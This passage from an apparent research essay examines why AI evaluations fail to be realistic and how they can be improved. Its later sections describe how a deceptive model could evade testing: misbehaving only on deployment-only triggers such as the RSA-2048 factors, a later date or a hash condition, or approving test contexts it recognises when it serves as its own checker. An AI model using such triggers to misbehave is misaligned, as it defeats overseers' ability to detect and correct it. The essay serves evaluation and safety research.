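For the 13 kinds of harmful content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 cases. Prompts selected for being difficult predicted it correctly in 7. Averaged over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, however, the simulation did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. Its largest error was in predicting how often the model would use the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases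 per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and the real software.

Privacy limits which conversations researchers can use. The main study used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software first removed identifying details. The study excluded temporary chats, business accounts, developers' API traffic and OpenAI's coding agent, as well as conversations with attachments, which were left out for technical reasons. Outside researchers have no access to such logs. They can use WildChat instead, but forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT data.

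Rare failures are a harder problem. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of 1 million has about a 10% chance of containing it, and a 95% chance would take about 30 million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards, but this doesn't help with situations that haven't happened yet. If the coding agent would insert a backdoor only for a customer who has never written in, no stored conversation contains the relevant context, so someone still has to write it.

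Agents create another difficulty, because a new reply may call tools whose results nobody recorded. OpenAI has a model simulate those results. On about 120,000 internal coding sessions, a judge based on GPT-5.4 took the simulation for the real session in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator had no extra help. The rate rose to 49.5% when the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only versions of network services. GPT-5.4 was also the simulator, and the researchers had tuned its instructions against this judge over eight rounds while also improving the judge. GPT-6 Astra's higher rate of voiced suspicion in simulated coding work suggests the problem isn't solved for newer models.

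### Paraphrasing

Having a second model reword a self-written context is cheap, but it mostly exchanges one machine style for another. If $P$ is the paraphraser, $M$ the target and $H$ human writers, the wording now provides this much evidence that a machine wrote it:

$$\log\frac{p_P(x)}{p_H(x)}=\log\frac{p_P(x)}{p_M(x)}+\log\frac{p_M(x)}{p_H(x)}$$

Paraphrasing makes the first term on the right positive on average, so the text looks less like the target's own. The sum stays positive as long as $P$ doesn't write like a person. Since models seem to react little to their own authorship as such, paraphrasing probably removes the less important part.

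Indirect evidence suggests that rewording alone may not hide a text's source. Sun and colleagues' classifier could usually still identify the source model after another model had rephrased the text. Singh and Chaudhary's edits changed small models' verdicts, but those edits targeted wordings known to influence the models. Rewording also leaves the customer's story unchanged.

The target's own earlier replies are an exception, because they should be in the target's style. Having another model paraphrase a whole transcript may improve the customer's messages but make the agent's worse, since Wang and colleagues found reworded replies easier to detect.

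### What a model's own check can establish

Asking the target to read each context and discarding the ones it recognises may still leave some that it can recognise. The model may do better with a different question or with time to reason, as Claude Opus 4.5 did at detecting inserted reasoning. A check that asks for an immediate answer could pass contexts that the same model would recognise while working on the task.

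As a hypothetical example, suppose the target would recognise 60% of all drafts, and the check rejects 80% of those and 5% of the others. Out of 100 drafts, 12 recognisable ones and 38 others pass, so the target would still recognise 24% of the final set. If the misses are random, running the same check again reduces this to about 6%. If the check misses a draft because the check's prompt doesn't point to the relevant clue, the second run passes that draft again, and the share stays close to 24%.

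Selection makes this worse, since a writer that revises until it passes a check learns what passes that check. Ahlqvist and colleagues used the target model as critic, selector and judge of the final win rate, so part of the gain may be specific to that model's stated judgements of realism, though the drop in voiced suspicion suggests that not all of it was. Wang and colleagues used transcripts of misbehaving agents from a pipeline in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and Claude Sonnet 4 checked until each transcript passed a threshold. Using separate models avoids a shared blind spot if each can detect what the other misses, but Sonnet 4 is older than some of the models that later read the transcripts.

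Filtering contexts by the target's output during the test does not remove those it recognises without saying so. Kissane and colleagues instructed the auditor to go back and rewrite its message whenever the target's output expressed suspicion. The final transcripts contained less expressed suspicion, but the researchers eventually abandoned the method.

A target that serves as its own checker also gains influence over the test, since it could approve contexts it recognises and reject those that would expose it. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this, but they did not test for it. They expect that researchers could detect it in current models.

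### Signals that no tester can produce

All these remedies assume that a test fails because something in it looks wrong. A model could also behave well by default and misbehave only when it sees something that the real world can supply and a tester can't. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) describes this problem with an example from Paul Christiano. Adversarial training means searching for inputs on which a model behaves badly and training it to behave well on them. Suppose the model misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. Nobody had published the factors at the time, but somebody probably would one day. The model could check a proposed pair with one multiplication, but a tester who knew the rule would still have to factor the number to write the triggering input.

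The same holds for any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy. The date is a more ordinary signal, because training data is older than the inputs a model receives in use. A tester can type a later date but doesn't know what will have happened by then. A model could even use a condition that nobody has proved possible to satisfy, such as the text having a SHA-512 hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) made up entirely of zeros.

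*Deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness* contains a more recent form of the argument. A misaligned model could avoid detection without recognising any tests, as long as it occasionally recognised real use and reasoned strategically enough to misbehave only then. Making tests more realistic wouldn't expose such a model, because it would still behave well by default in a test that looked like ordinary use.

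The strategy has drawbacks for the model. The rarer the signal, the longer the model behaves well, and one that waits for RSA-2048 may never act. Testers also control everything an agent reads, including the output of a program it runs to verify a signature, so a cautious model could trust only what it can check in its own reasoning. Ahlqvist and colleagues think that current models rarely game evaluations. But more ordinary signals, such as a long and consistent history of work with the same people, could be difficult enough to fake.

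Christiano's reply was to relax the tester's task. Instead of constructing the input, the tester describes it, for instance as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input. An overseer then estimates how often deployment would produce a matching input and how likely the model would be to misbehave on it. If $\alpha$ is a description, the risk is roughly that of the worst one:

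$$P(\text{misbehaviour})\approx\max_{\alpha}\;P(\alpha)\times P(\text{misbehaviour}\mid\alpha)$$

If a description fits 1 in 10,000 real inputs and the model would misbehave on 90% of those, the product of the two probabilities is 0.009%. Christiano had wanted to exclude unfair descriptions, such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because every model fails on those inputs by definition. In Hubinger's version, the first factor gives such descriptions little weight if the inputs are improbable.

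The second factor is the difficult one, because nobody can run the model on an input that nobody can write. With a self-written context, a researcher can run the model and observe what it does. Here the overseer has to infer the model's behaviour from its internals, and Hubinger's proposal depends on tools for doing so that a deceptive model can't fool.

Steering offers a limited version of the same idea. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, steering made a model act as if it were deployed, but the researchers had trained in the test-specific behaviour themselves, so they knew what to look for. Another precaution, listed in *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, is to limit what models read about evaluations during training. A model would then know less about what tests look like, but it could still wait for a signal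 that no test contains.
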